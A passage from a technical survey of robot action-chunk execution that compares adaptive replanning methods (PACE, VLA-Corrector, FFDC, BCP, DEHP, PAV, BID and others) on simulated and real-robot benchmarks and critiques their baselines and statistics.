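| Stack two bowls | 95.3% (h = 8) | 88.3% | 95.6% |

The best constant horizons for each task average 80.3%, and PACE averages 79.8%. This comparison favors the constants, because each is the best of 50 noisy scores from 300 episodes. PACE therefore roughly matches a full search for each task without running one. It also beats the constant horizon equal to its own average on all six tasks, by 1.6 to 10.6 points, so its timing helps beyond the effect of average length.

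The gains are smaller elsewhere. With GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO, PACE scored 95.3%, against 94.5% for executing all 16 actions. On real robots, PACE raised average success from 50.7% to 70.4%, but the baseline executed all 50 actions. Only one real task, placing objects on a plate, was also tested with shorter fixed values of h. There PACE succeeded in 88% of trials, against 87% for h = 5 and 82% for h = 25. PACE's practical advantage over h = 5 was that it made 85% fewer policy calls per successful episode.

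PACE can miss a change of phase that has no clear valley, as its paper acknowledges. People who watched videos of 89 successful episodes marked 447 phase changes without knowing when the robot had replanned. Of PACE's 385 replans at valleys, 80% fell within a tenth of a second of a marked change, compared with 42% to 46% of randomly placed replans. However, 31% of the marked changes had no replan near them.

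Another failure happened even though PACE replanned at sensible moments. A robot had to open a pencil case with one arm and insert a pen with the other. The case was only partly open when the robot tried to insert the pen. PACE shortened the chunks to seven and six actions around the insertion, but every new chunk kept moving the pen toward the case. The policy received new images but didn't go back to finish opening the case.

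### Uncertainty or the phase of the task

CA3C and Mixture of Horizons measure disagreement between predictions, and DVAC measures how unsettled a single prediction is, so all three measure forms of uncertainty. Spatial Attention measures how much an outdated image matters, a value that can be high even when the policy is certain. The meaning of AutoHorizon's weights is unclear. PACE detects only the phase of the task.

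In practice, the other signals also vary with the phase of the task. Feng and colleagues had an AI model label the steps of 40 LIBERO episodes as either free movement or precise work such as grasping. V was higher during precise work in all four suites, although the correlation between the label and DVAC's horizon was only about −0.27. Spatial Attention peaks during grasping and insertion, and AutoHorizon's chunks get shorter when the arm handles an object. The arm largely slows down at these same moments, so a speed curve can identify many of them with almost no computation.

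When an uncertainty-based method beats a fixed horizon, the gain may therefore come from replanning at convenient points in the movement. At a valley the arm is already slow, so a new chunk that differs from the old one causes less of a jump. Showing that uncertainty itself is useful would require beating a phase detector that makes a similar number of calls.

In the RoboTwin test, AAC and AutoHorizon did not. The group that developed PACE ran that test. Their version of AAC also kept the original minimum-movement threshold of 3.0, which may not suit the joint angles of two arms.

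Uncertainty should matter most in unfamiliar scenes, where the phase of the task is the same as usual but the policy is less reliable. Li, Wang and colleagues moved the objects in LIBERO 3 to 9 cm beyond their usual range. CA3C improved the three policies by 1.8 to 4.3 points in this test, compared with 0 to 2 points on standard LIBERO, but these gains are only relative to the policies' default horizons. PACE's simulated tests used RoboTwin's clean setting and standard LIBERO, so they don't show how well a speed cue works when the objects have moved.

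## Stopping a chunk midway and learning when to replan

The rules described so far choose the horizon from what the policy predicted at the start of the chunk. If a cup slips out of the gripper two actions later, the horizon stays the same. The cameras keep recording while the robot moves, and processing one image takes much less computation than generating a new chunk. Some methods therefore use each new image to check whether the rest of the chunk still fits the scene. Others learn how long to execute a chunk from successful and failed episodes, without a hand-chosen signal.

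### Stopping after a lasting deviation

*VLA-Corrector* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) adds a monitor to a VLA without changing the VLA's weights. The monitor is a separate network of about 40 million parameters. It uses the action the robot is executing and the VLA's visual features to predict how those features should change over the next few steps. The features are the numbers that the VLA's image encoder produces from the camera image. Pan and colleagues train the monitor on demonstrations, where most movements go to plan.

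When the next images arrive, the software computes how the features really changed and compares the two directions:

E = 1 − cos(predicted change, actual change).

E is 0 if the predicted and actual feature changes point the same way, about 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are opposite. If the gripper lifts but the cup stays on the table, the features change in a different direction than predicted, and E rises.

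A single high score may come from a shadow or a blurred frame, so the robot abandons the chunk only after E has stayed above a threshold for several steps in a row. The threshold is the median of the recent scores plus a multiple of their median distance from that median. If the recent scores are 0.10, 0.11, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, the median is 0.11 and the median distance is 0.01, so a multiple of 5 gives a threshold of 0.16. Because the threshold follows the recent scores, a mismatch that builds up slowly can go undetected. DVAC's moving threshold has the same weakness.

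After stopping, the robot discards the remaining actions and replans. An ordinary replan may produce another poor motion, since the arm is still in a position that the policy handles badly, so Pan and colleagues guide this one policy call. They subtract the actual change in the features from the predicted change to get a direction that would undo the drift. At each denoising step, they estimate the first action of the new chunk and use the monitor network to predict its effect. They then shift the denoising velocity so that the predicted effect points more in that direction.

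They tested this on MetaWorld, a simulated benchmark with four groups of tasks graded by difficulty. Percentages are averages over the four groups. π0.5 with a fixed horizon succeeded in 48.7% of episodes. Stopping chunks early raised this to 60.35%, and guiding the next plan raised it to 64.35%, although guidance lowered success on the second-hardest group from 50.0% to 47.5%. In Pan and colleagues' sweep of fixed horizons, π0.5 also reached about 64% at the short end, but with about four times as many policy calls as at the long end. The monitor's main advantage on this benchmark is therefore that it needs fewer policy calls.

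The size of that advantage is uncertain. The paper also reports a smaller rise, from the same 48.7% baseline to 58.7%, and its figure for policy calls (4.98 per episode, against 5.15 for the baseline) comes from that result. For a second model, SmolVLA, it reports both 66.65% and 73.0%, against a baseline of 61.9%.

The RoboTwin test is more convincing because it includes a fixed schedule with the same computing time per step. Each row covers 5,000 episodes with π0.5.

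| Schedule | Success | Policy calls per episode | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 50 | 65.4% | 5.74 | 8.10 ms |
| h = 30 | 69.4% | 9.41 | 9.98 ms |
| VLA-Corrector, up to 50 | 73.1% | 6.88 | 10.02 ms |

VLA-Corrector's 3.7-point lead over h = 30 is about four standard errors. It made 27% fewer calls than that schedule but needed as much time per step, so monitoring and guidance took up the time saved by making fewer calls. A horizon shorter than 30 might also have scored higher, though it would have needed more computation.

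Pan and colleagues tested VLA-Corrector on a real arm, with 20 trials on each of nine tasks. Out of 60 trials per group, it raised successes from 42 to 47 on ordinary pick-and-place tasks, from 34 to 44 on tasks that need precise alignment, and from 24 to 41 when a person moved the object or its target during the attempt. A monitor like this should help most when something moves unexpectedly, and the gain was largest in that last group. The study compared it only with the plain policy, though, so a shorter fixed horizon might have produced some of the same gains.

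They also labeled the phases of MetaWorld episodes by hand and found that 83.7% of the interruptions fell in critical phases such as grasping and alignment. That share is impressive only if those phases take up much less than 83.7% of the time. A chunk that goes wrong during a grasp also changes the image more than one that goes wrong in free space, so the monitor may partly be detecting the task phase, as PACE does deliberately.

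### Comparing the predicted future with the real one

Some policies, called world action models, generate a chunk of actions together with a compressed video of the expected result. In *When to Trust Imagination*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build on one such model, Motus, which they train to predict 64 actions at a time. They add a small network, Future Forward Dynamics Causal Attention (FFDC), that checks the rest of the plan during execution.

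At each check, FFDC receives the instruction, the latest real image, the predicted images before and after the current moment, and the next stretch of planned actions. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for whether those actions are still worth executing. The robot continues if the score is at least 0.5 and replans otherwise. The software stores every input except the latest image when it generates the plan, so a check takes 0.015 seconds.

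Wang and colleagues train FFDC on examples labelled executable or not executable. The executable examples come from demonstrations and a few successful runs. The others come from a few failed runs and from good action sequences that they damage on purpose by swapping the order of actions, reversing the gripper command, adding noise to the second half or shrinking the last movements.

They compared FFDC with fixed horizons and three simpler checks on the 50 RoboTwin tasks, using the same model throughout. The first check compares compressed versions of the predicted and real images, and the second compares their pixels. The third, SGAC, reruns the whole model and compares the new actions with the old ones.

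| Schedule | Success, clean scenes | Success, randomized scenes |
|---|---|---|
| h = 16 | 84.6% | 83.8% |
| h = 32 | 87.5% | 86.9% |
| h = 48 | 87.5% | 86.1% |
| h = 64 | 87.5% | 87.4% |
| Compare compressed images | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| Compare pixels | 86.7% | 85.1% |
| SGAC | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| FFDC | 88.9% | 88.2% |

FFDC beats the best fixed horizon by 1.4 points in clean scenes and 0.8 in randomized ones. Both gains are small, and with 5,000 episodes per cell the standard error of a difference is about 0.65 points, so probably only the clean-scene gain is real. The paper emphasises a larger gain, 2.5 points with 69% fewer calls, but that is over a version of Motus trained to predict and execute only 16 actions. FFDC also took longer than h = 64 to finish a task (13.5 seconds against 11.1 in clean scenes).

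The three simpler checks all did worse than executing 64 actions with no check. A mismatch between the predicted and the real image can be harmless, and stopping for it triggers a replan that may not help. The comparison of compressed images resembles VLA-Corrector's score, but VLA-Corrector also requires the mismatch to last and guides the replan. Its better results therefore don't contradict these.

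On a real two-armed robot with six tasks, FFDC succeeded in 75.0% of trials, compared with 61.7% for h = 64 and 65.8% for a separately trained 16-action model. The per-task success rates are all multiples of five, which suggests 20 trials per task. If so, FFDC's lead is about two standard errors over h = 64 and about one and a half over the 16-action model. FFDC made only 0.22 more policy calls per episode than h = 64, while the 16-action model made almost four times as many calls.

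Wang and colleagues also tested the checker without letting it trigger replanning. In about 2,000 episodes matched by task and starting position, the h = 64 schedule failed in 77.8% of the cases where FFDC would have replanned and in 31.6% of the cases where FFDC would have continued. The score therefore helps predict failure, but it misses many failures.

Training such a checker requires failures, and human operators produce some of them while recording demonstrations. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses these failed attempts, which researchers usually discard. Its system, VINE, has a planner that proposes sequences of subgoals, such as picking up a spoon, and predicts how each would change the scene. VINE estimates the probability that each sequence reaches the goal before an unrecoverable failure, and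 a controller based on π0 executes the best one. At the end of each subgoal, the robot moves on if the scene matches the prediction, so VINE checks progress at a coarser scale than the other methods here. It builds the tree of possible plans once, before the robot moves, because searching during the task would take too long.

### How much the timing of a replan matters

Checking a chunk during execution is worthwhile only if replanning at some moments works better than at others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Continue or Replan?*. They ran LingBot-VLA, which predicts 50 actions at a time, on the 50 RoboTwin tasks. The robot executed the first φ actions of the first chunk and all 50 actions of every later chunk. With φ = 23, for example, it replanned after 23 actions, then after 73, 123 and so on. All 50 values of φ have the same horizon and nearly the same number of policy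 calls, and differ only in when the robot replans.

Success on a task of placing two shoes in a box ranged from 80% to 92% depending on φ. The average over all tasks was 93.65% with the best φ for each task and 82.5% with the worst. The original schedule scored 88.52%. The paper gives the gap between best and worst as 11.30 points, though the two averages differ by 11.15.

Most of this gap could be noise. Xu and colleagues picked the best and worst of 50 measured scores for each task, so a gap would appear even if all 50 schedules were equally good. They don't report how many episodes they ran for each φ. If they ran 100 and success rates matched LingBot-VLA's published ones on these tasks, the best and worst of 50 equally good schedules would differ by about ten points on average. The difference would be smaller with more episodes or if every schedule were tested from the same starting positions.

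Two other results also match what noise would produce. The best average is about as far above the original schedule as the worst is below it. The best values of φ are spread evenly between 1 and 50, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that critical moments come at different times in different tasks. Rerunning the chosen values of φ on new starting positions would show how much of the gap is real.

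*PACE* provides better evidence that timing matters, because on six tasks its method beat a constant horizon equal to the method's own average horizon.

### Learning to continue or stop

Xu and colleagues propose the Bernoulli-Continuation Policy (BCP), a small network of about 16 million parameters that learns when to end each chunk. It is attached to a VLA whose weights stay fixed. Its inputs are the planned actions and features that the VLA has already computed from the images and the instruction, so it adds only 2 milliseconds to a call that takes 938.

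BCP can choose horizons of 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 50. Instead of scoring these eight options separately, it makes up to seven decisions in order. The first is whether to continue from 15 actions to 20, the next from 20 to 25, and so on. If p_i is the probability of continuing at decision i, the probability of stopping at the k-th option is

P(k) = p_1 · p_2 · … · p_(k−1) · (1 − p_k),

and the probability of executing all 50 actions is the product of all seven. Suppose the first four probabilities are 0.9 and the fifth, which decides whether to go beyond 35 actions, is 0.2. The robot then executes exactly 35 actions with probability 0.9⁴ · 0.8 = 0.52.

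A chunk of 40 actions and one of 50 share their first 40 actions, and this structure reflects that. If the network learns that continuing past 35 is a mistake, the probabilities of 40, 45 and 50 all fall. When hanging a mug on a rack, this version succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 78% for a version that scored each length separately.

Nobody can label the correct horizon for a chunk, because its effect depends on all the later chunks as well. Xu and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, in which the network tries different horizons and learns from the outcomes. From each starting position, the robot makes seven attempts with BCP and one with the fixed horizon. A failed attempt gets a reward of zero. A successful one gets

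R = 1 + 0.7 · η if it made fewer calls than the fixed schedule (η above 0),

R = 1 + 0.3 · η if it made more (η below 0),

where η = tanh(log(C_fixed / C)) and C is the number of policy calls. If the fixed schedule needed six calls, a success with four earns 1.27 and a success with nine earns 0.88. Extra calls cost little as long as the task succeeds. The attempt's reward relative to the other seven then determines whether the network's choices in that attempt become more or less likely.

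Without the term for policy calls, the network drifted toward short horizons. On the mug task, it made 13.8 calls per episode and succeeded 83% of the time without the term, compared with 10.2 calls and 87% with it. Fine-tuning the 443 million parameters of the VLA that generate the actions, while keeping the horizon at 50, gave a success rate of 79%. So on this task, learning when to replan helped about as much as fine-tuning the actions.

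Across all 50 RoboTwin tasks, BCP raised LingBot-VLA's success rate from 89.88% to 93.94% in clean scenes and from 88.78% to 92.84% in randomized scenes, which it had not seen in training. Success on the mug task rose from 41% to 87%, which accounts for more than a fifth of the gain in clean scenes. BCP kept most chunks long, executing about 44 actions per call on average, compared with 50 for the fixed schedule. The estimated time per episode fell slightly, from 10.43 to 10.24 seconds, because the robot finished in fewer steps.

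The paper also reports an 11-point gain on the 13 tasks where the original policy scored below 90%. Choosing tasks for their low scores exaggerates the gain, because some of those scores were low by chance and would have risen if the original policy had been run again.

With π0.5, BCP raised success on LIBERO from 97.0% to 98.7%. After training only on ordinary LIBERO, it did as well as AAC on LIBERO-Pro when objects moved a little and better when they moved far.

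| Shift | Plain policy | AAC | BCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53.2% | 57.4% | 57.0% |
| 0.3 | 29.9% | 35.3% | 39.4% |
| 0.4 | 9.5% | 11.8% | 16.8% |

The figures for the plain policy and AAC match those Liang and colleagues published, so BCP's lead may come partly from differences between test setups. BCP's average of 37.7% is still well above the 33.0% that Ben-Ami and colleagues got when they reran the plain policy.

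On a real two-armed robot, BCP raised success from 74% to 92% at grasping a slippery bottle and from 44% to 84% at hanging a mug. AAC reached 48% at hanging the mug. The fixed schedule executed all 50 actions, and the real-robot test didn't include a shorter fixed length.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that BCP can't repair a bad plan. For example, ACT, an older and much smaller policy, never succeeded at moving a stapler in RoboTwin's clean scenes, with or without BCP. Over the 13 difficult tasks, BCP raised ACT's average success rate only from 16.1% to 21.5%.

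### Eight other rules on the same policy

Xu and colleagues tested eight alternatives to BCP on LingBot-VLA, using the same 50 tasks in clean scenes: a random horizon, fixed horizons of 20, 30 and 40, AAC, AutoHorizon, Uncertainty Proxy, and Action Trigger, another rule from the AutoHorizon paper. Nearly all gained little over executing all 50 actions, or did worse. The fixed horizon of 20 did not beat the full chunk, and AAC and Uncertainty Proxy also took much longer per episode. These results agree with *PACE*'s test on RoboTwin, where AAC and AutoHorizon gained little over the best fixed horizon, and with AAC's loss on RoboCasa.

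However, the comparison on LingBot-VLA is uneven, because BCP learned from successes and failures on the benchmark's own tasks and the other rules did not. A fairer baseline would be a fixed horizon chosen separately for each task after trial runs, which the comparison doesn't include. In *PACE*'s test, choosing among only three horizons in this way added almost five points to the average.

### Much larger gains on precise assembly

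In *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies*, Zhao, Bogdanovic and colleagues (2026) trained a similar rule for much smaller policies and reported much larger gains. Their method, DEHP, takes the current state and the whole predicted chunk and assigns a probability to each horizon from 1 to H. It learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for success and no penalty for policy calls. Rewards are discounted per robot step rather than per chunk. Zhao and colleagues prove that this makes the objective the same as if the robot decided at every step, so long chunks gain no artificial advantage.

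They tested it in simulation with diffusion policies that receive the exact positions of the objects instead of camera images.

| Task | Best or tuned fixed horizon | DEHP |
|---|---|---|
| Insert three pegs, no added noise | 71.5% (h = 6) | 93.2% |
| Insert three pegs, most noise | 37.7% (h = 6) | 61.4% |
| Attach one table leg | 70.3% (h = 24) | 95.2% |
| Assemble a round table, small position changes | 29.9% | 93.8% |
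| Assemble a round table, medium position changes | 18.5% | 53.0% |
| Join a needle and a syringe in mid-air | 10.2% | 29.0% |

The noise is random error that the simulator adds to each action. At the highest noise level, a fixed horizon of 2 did better than 6, but 6 is still the baseline because it was best with little noise, so the gain in the second row is too large. The gains elsewhere are far larger than any hand-designed rule has achieved over a well-chosen fixed horizon.

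One reason may be that these tasks need precision. The tightest peg has a clearance of 2 millimetres, and DEHP chose horizons close to 1 while inserting it and long ones while the arm moved freely. The demonstrations may also contribute, because a program recorded them with randomly chosen waypoints that the policy can't see. Zeng and colleagues added similar habits to their scripted demonstrator to make longer horizons work better. A fixed horizon then has to be long enough for one consistent approach and short enough to correct the insertion, while a learned horizon can change between the two.

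These results show that varying the horizon can make a fixed policy much more successful, but they all come from simulation and don't show whether a network could learn the same timing from camera images. DEHP still failed 71% of the time on the needle task, and Zhao and colleagues suggest improving the policy as well as its timing.

### Predicting whether the chunk will work

A monitor that compares predictions with the camera image won't stop a robot whose policy confidently reaches for the wrong place, because the scene changes as the monitor predicted. *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the robot misses a grasp while both the policy's consistency and the match between prediction and image remain high.

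Before each chunk, the verifier PAV estimates how much of it the robot can execute without losing its chance of completing the task. A small network predicts the VLA's internal features after 5, 10, 15 actions and so on. A second network turns each prediction into a score q for that block of five actions. At each block, PAV multiplies the scores from the start of the chunk up to and including that block, then takes the √k-th root of the product, where k is the number of blocks so far. Without the root, long chunks would almost never pass. The robot stops before the first block at which the result falls below 0.9.

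If the scores are 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.80, the results are 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.86. The robot executes three blocks, or 15 actions.

Kim and colleagues train the scores on complete episodes, knowing only whether each one succeeded. Training raises the score of every block in a successful episode. For a failed episode, it lowers only the product of the scores, since most of the blocks may have been fine. Suppose a failed episode has ten blocks and training pushes the product down to 0.1. Ten scores of 0.79 would give roughly that product, and so would one score of 0.1 and nine of 1. An additional penalty on the sum of 1 − q is 2.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, so it pushes training towards giving one block a low score.

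On a real arm, they tested π0.5 with 50-action chunks on three tasks with 30 trials each.

| Schedule | Cube in tray | Stack cubes | Press button | Average | Replans per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 5 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 23.3% | 16.7% | 69.6 |
| h = 10 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 40.0% | 41.1% | 36.5 |
| h = 30 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 53.3% | 40.0% | 12.0 |
| h = 50 | 26.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 36.7% | 6.9 |
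| PAV | 80.0% | 66.7% | 76.7% | 74.4% | 12.9 |

PAV succeeded in 74.4% of trials, against 41.1% for the best constant horizon, and replanned about a third as often. This is the largest real-robot gain over a range of fixed horizons described so far. Choosing the best constant separately for each task would give 54.4%, which PAV beats by 20 points, or almost three standard errors. PAV executed 30 actions per chunk on average, but always executing 30 succeeded in 40.0% of trials, so the gain must come from when PAV shortened or extended the chunks.

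The simulated results are less impressive. With 50-action chunks on LIBERO, PAV scored 94.65%, compared with 87.45% for the best fixed horizon and 94.45% for AutoHorizon. PAV's 0.2-point lead over AutoHorizon amounts to four episodes in 2,000, and AutoHorizon needs no training and made slightly fewer calls. The real-robot test didn't include AutoHorizon. On the 50 RoboTwin tasks, PAV scored 58.6%, compared with 55.8% for a fixed horizon of 8.

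PAV is also very sensitive to its threshold. Kim and colleagues varied it on LIBERO with the same trained networks:

| Threshold | Success | Mean h | Policy calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 82.75% | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| 0.89 | 85.65% | 13.4 | 15.1 |
| 0.90 (default) | 94.65% | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| 0.91 | 89.45% | 9.7 | 19.7 |
| 0.92 | 88.30% | 7.6 | 25.1 |

When the threshold rises from 0.89 to 0.90, the average horizon hardly changes, but success jumps by nine points. It's hard to see how so small a change in execution could have such a large effect. The 0.90 row repeats the result of the main experiment, so a difference between runs may be part of the explanation. At 0.91, PAV beats a fixed horizon of 10 by two points with about the same number of calls, which is probably a safer estimate of its value on this benchmark. This sensitivity to the threshold also makes it hard to interpret the experiments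 in which Kim and colleagues removed parts of the method. Each removal lowered success by 7 to 11 points, but they kept the threshold at 0.90 for all versions, so some of the loss may only mean that the changed scores needed a different threshold.

### What the learned rules suggest about uncertainty

BCP and DEHP take the situation and the planned actions as input, but no measure of how much sampled chunks differ. Both learn through reinforcement learning which replanning times lead to success. In the comparison on LingBot-VLA, rules based on disagreement between samples did not come close to matching these learned methods, which suggests that disagreement is not the best cue for replanning.

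The networks seem to have learned to time replanning to the stages of the task. DEHP shortens chunks during alignment and insertion. In Xu and colleagues' examples, BCP ends a chunk just before the robot grasps a piece of bread or sets down a shoe. PACE's speed curve might mark many of the same moments, but no experiment has compared PACE with BCP or DEHP on the same policy.

This doesn't prove that uncertainty is useless. Xu and colleagues' network takes as input the velocities from the last denoising step, which may partly reflect how settled the chunk is. Adding the spread of the samples as an input to the learned rule would test whether the spread helps, but neither group did this. BCP's gains at the largest shifts on LIBERO-Pro also suggest that the VLA's features contain information about unfamiliar scenes, or at least that a rule trained on familiar scenes still works in unfamiliar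 ones.

### What the training costs

A hand-designed rule such as AAC or PACE works with an existing policy immediately or after a short calibration, while a rule learned from outcomes needs many attempts by the robot, including failures.

| Method | Data for training the rule |
|---|---|
| VLA-Corrector | the policy's demonstrations |
| FFDC | demonstrations, damaged copies of them, and a few successful and failed runs |
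| PAV | 6,000 simulated episodes for LIBERO, 50 episodes for each real task |
| BCP | about 300,000 simulated episodes for RoboTwin, 128 episodes on the real robot |
| DEHP | 1,000 simulations in parallel for 1,000 to 2,000 rounds, separately for each task |

The BCP figure assumes that each of 256 simulations runs one episode per round of data collection, with four rounds for each of 300 training steps. BCP's training ran on eight data-centre graphics processors. The real-robot figures are much smaller. PAV's trials last at most 500 actions at 15 per second, so 50 trials take less than half an hour of motion, plus the time a person needs to reset the scene. On real hardware, each failed trial can also mean a dropped object or a collision.

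BCP, DEHP and PAV each learn when to replan for one fixed version of a policy, so they may need new training episodes whenever someone updates it. The best constant horizon on the conveyor belt also changed after further training. BCP and PAV use the policy's internal features, so they can't simply be reused with another model. DEHP uses only the observation and the chunk, but Zhao and colleagues still trained it anew for every task.

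## Choosing among sampled action chunks

The rules described so far determine how much of a chunk the robot executes, and most of them don't change the chunk. Some chunks sampled from a generative policy are better than others, so the robot can also draw several, compare them and execute one. Extra samples add fairly little computing time when the processor handles them together. Ranking them is harder, because nobody knows in advance which chunk will work.

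### Continuing the previous plan

Liu and colleagues designed Bidirectional Decoding (BID) for robots that replan at every step, which react quickly but may switch routes from one step to the next. BID draws 16 chunks at every step and looks for one that continues the current plan. If two routes are equally likely, a single draw matches the previous route half the time. With 16 draws, the chance that none matches is about 1 in 65,000.

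BID measures the match with a score called backward coherence. It compares each new chunk with the chunk it chose one step earlier, over the steps that both cover:

L_B = Σ ρ^τ · ‖a_new(t + τ) − a_old(t + τ)‖,

where τ counts steps into the future and ρ is 0.5. Suppose the old chunk moves the arm 2, 4 and 6 cm to the left over the next three steps. A candidate that moves it 2.5, 4.5 and 6.5 cm to the left scores 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875. A candidate that goes 2, 4 and 6 cm to the right scores 4 + 4 + 3 = 11. The weights halve at every step, so the first three steps carry about 88% of the total. Two routes that separate only ten steps ahead get almost the same score.

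Staying close to the old chunk also preserves its mistakes. BID therefore adds a second score, forward contrast, which uses a weaker version of the policy: a copy saved early in training, after 10 to 100 passes through the data instead of 100 to 1,000. BID draws 16 chunks from this copy as well. From each set of 16 it keeps the three chunks closest to the old plan, so that it compares chunks on the same route, and computes

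L_F = (1/16) · (summed distance to the three strong chunks − summed distance to the three weak chunks).

The robot uses the candidate with the lowest L_B + L_F. The score favours chunks that resemble what the trained policy usually does (the strong samples) and differ from what it did before it had learned the task properly (the weak samples). Liu and colleagues found that without the weak samples, the score favours the most typical chunk, which can repeat the policy's errors, and that without the strong samples, it tends to favour rare chunks.

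### The cost of replanning at every step

Liu and colleagues base their case for BID on a trade-off, which they illustrate with a toy simulation of 11 positions in a row. A demonstrator walks from position 0 to position 10 and pauses for several steps at position 5. Each forward move fails with probability δ. As in the earlier example of the paused gripper, the learner can reproduce the pause only by executing a chunk that contains it. The table gives the distance between the learner's and the demonstrator's action distributions, so lower values mean better imitation.

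| Execution horizon | δ = 0 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1 | 4.03 | 1.43 | 0.36 |
| h = 3 | 2.07 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| h = 5 | 1.54 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| h = 7 | 1.06 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| h = 10 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 1.11 |

With no noise, the learner should play out the whole chunk. With moderate noise, a horizon of five works best. With a lot of noise, the learner should replan at every step, because the actual state soon differs from the one it planned for. BID tries to combine the benefits of long and short horizons by replanning at every step and selecting sampled chunks that keep its actions consistent.

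On seven simulated arm tasks with diffusion policies, BID raised success by a relative 32%, and combining it with temporal ensembling raised the gain to 46%. However, the baseline also replanned at every step, which is usually a bad schedule. On Lift, in which the arm only has to pick up a cube, this baseline succeeded in 12% of episodes and BID in 58%. *KDPE* (Rosasco, Ceola and colleagues, 2025) reports 100% on Lift for a plain diffusion policy that executes eight actions per call. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the *KDPE* policy sees images and Liu and colleagues' policy receives the exact state, but the gap is large. On this task, BID recovered much of the success lost to constant replanning, and executing more actions per call would have avoided most of that loss.

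A separate test on Push-T included playing out chunks as an alternative. It used VQ-BeT, an autoregressive transformer policy, and added noise of three strengths to the robot's actions.

| Schedule | No noise | Medium noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play out chunks | 64.0% | 26.9% | 13.0% |
| Play out chunks, BID selection | 66.1% | 31.4% | 16.0% |
| Replan every step | 48.9% | 38.3% | 29.5% |
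| Replan every step, BID selection | 54.4% | 45.3% | 31.7% |

Selection helped in every condition tested. Averaged over the three noise levels, backward coherence alone raised the closed-loop score from 38.9% to 41.4%, and forward contrast raised it to 43.8%. But without noise, playing out a randomly drawn chunk still beat BID with constant replanning by almost ten percentage points. BID was worth the extra computation when something disturbed the robot. Liu and colleagues tried no horizon between constant replanning and playing out the full chunk, so a moderate one might have done as well as BID under medium noise.

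BID doubled the computing time per step from about 13 to 26 milliseconds on an Nvidia A5000 processor. Almost all of that increase came with the first eight samples. Going from 8 to 32 samples added less than two milliseconds and raised the success rate by 1.5 points.

The results on real arms are more impressive, though each setting had only 20 trials. In one task, an operator pulled a cup on a string while the robot tried to grasp it and set it on a saucer. The policy had trained only on stationary cups. BID's success rate was at least twice that of the alternatives, which included executing each chunk in full, replanning at every step and temporal ensembling. BID ran without the weak policy because no early copy of the network was available.

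### Steering a single chunk

Searching through samples wastes computation when the policy's chunks vary a lot, because most samples then follow a different route from the previous chunk. *Self-Guided Action Diffusion* (Malhotra, Liu and Finn, 2025) instead samples one chunk and guides it during denoising. At each denoising step, the method measures the weighted squared distance between the unfinished chunk and the previous one, again with weights that halve at every future step. It then shifts the unfinished chunk to reduce this distance, with a guidance weight β setting the size of the shift.

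On Push-T, one steered sample did about as well as the best of 16 unsteered ones. Across the simulated benchmarks, steering raised success by 71.4% in relative terms over a single random draw. The gain on Push-T was 26.5% when the target moved and 9% when it stood still. The gain was also larger when the demonstrations were more varied, rising on the Square task from 6.4% with fairly uniform demonstrations to 14.3% with very varied ones.

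These comparisons have the same weak baseline as BID's, a robot that executes one action per call. The gains of 28.4% on RoboCasa and 12% on a suite of two-armed tasks with GR00T N1 also come from this setting. The later GR00T N1.5 lost about 13 points on RoboCasa when Liang and colleagues cut the horizon from 16 to 2, so much of the improvement may only recover the performance lost to the short horizon. When Malhotra and colleagues let the robot execute 16 actions per call on Push-T, steering made little difference. They also searched by hand for the best β in each setting, which they name as the method's main limitation.

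A method with a confusingly similar name pushes the chunk the other way. So, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Behavior Cloning via Self-Guidance and Adaptive Chunking*, run the network on the current observation and on the previous one, and exaggerate the difference. With ε for the network's noise estimate, x for the unfinished chunk and s for the observation,

ε_new = (1 + w) · ε(x, s_now) − w · ε(x, s_before).

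If the estimate for one number is 0.30 with the current observation and 0.20 with the previous one, a guidance weight w of 1 adds the difference of 0.10 to the current estimate, giving 0.40. This moves the chunk away from what would have suited the old scene. If the estimates change smoothly from step to step, it also approximates a guess at the scene one step ahead. This guidance makes the robot respond faster to change, while Malhotra and colleagues' steering keeps it on its plan.

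Because the guidance does not improve consistency, So and colleagues add a rule for keeping or replacing the old chunk. The robot generates a new chunk at every step and compares its first action with the next action in the old chunk, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two actions point in exactly the same direction. If the similarity is at least 0.97, the robot continues with the old chunk and appends the last action of the new one. Otherwise, it switches to the new chunk. Suppose the old chunk would next move the gripper 3 mm to the right and 4 mm forward. If the new chunk would move it 3.2 mm right and 3.9 mm forward, the similarity is 0.999 and the robot keeps the old chunk. If the new chunk would move it 4 mm right and 3 mm forward, the similarity is 0.96 and the robot switches.

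The rule has two weaknesses. First, cosine similarity ignores length, so if the actions are such displacements, a new chunk that moves in the same direction at a tenth of the speed counts as identical. Second, a single new sample may differ from the old plan only because it follows another valid route. Where two routes are equally likely, the robot could switch between them at every other step. BID would search its samples for one that stays on the old route. The guidance from So and colleagues narrows the spread of the samples, which may reduce the switching in practice.

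So and colleagues compared their method with BID on six tasks. With 30 denoising steps per chunk, they reported a gain of 12.27% over BID, using one sixteenth of the arithmetic, and 23.25% over the plain policy. On Push-T with a slowly drifting block, the robot covered 72% of the target area with their method, 45% with BID and 32% with the plain policy. With the 100 denoising steps that Diffusion Policy originally used, the method beat the plain policy by 19.63% and BID by 7.58% under disturbances. In static scenes, where all methods executed eight actions per call, the gains were only 1.90% and 1.23%. The researchers set the guidance weight separately for each task, between 0.62 and 4.42, but left BID at its default settings. The rule still needs a policy call at every step.

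### Picking the most typical sample

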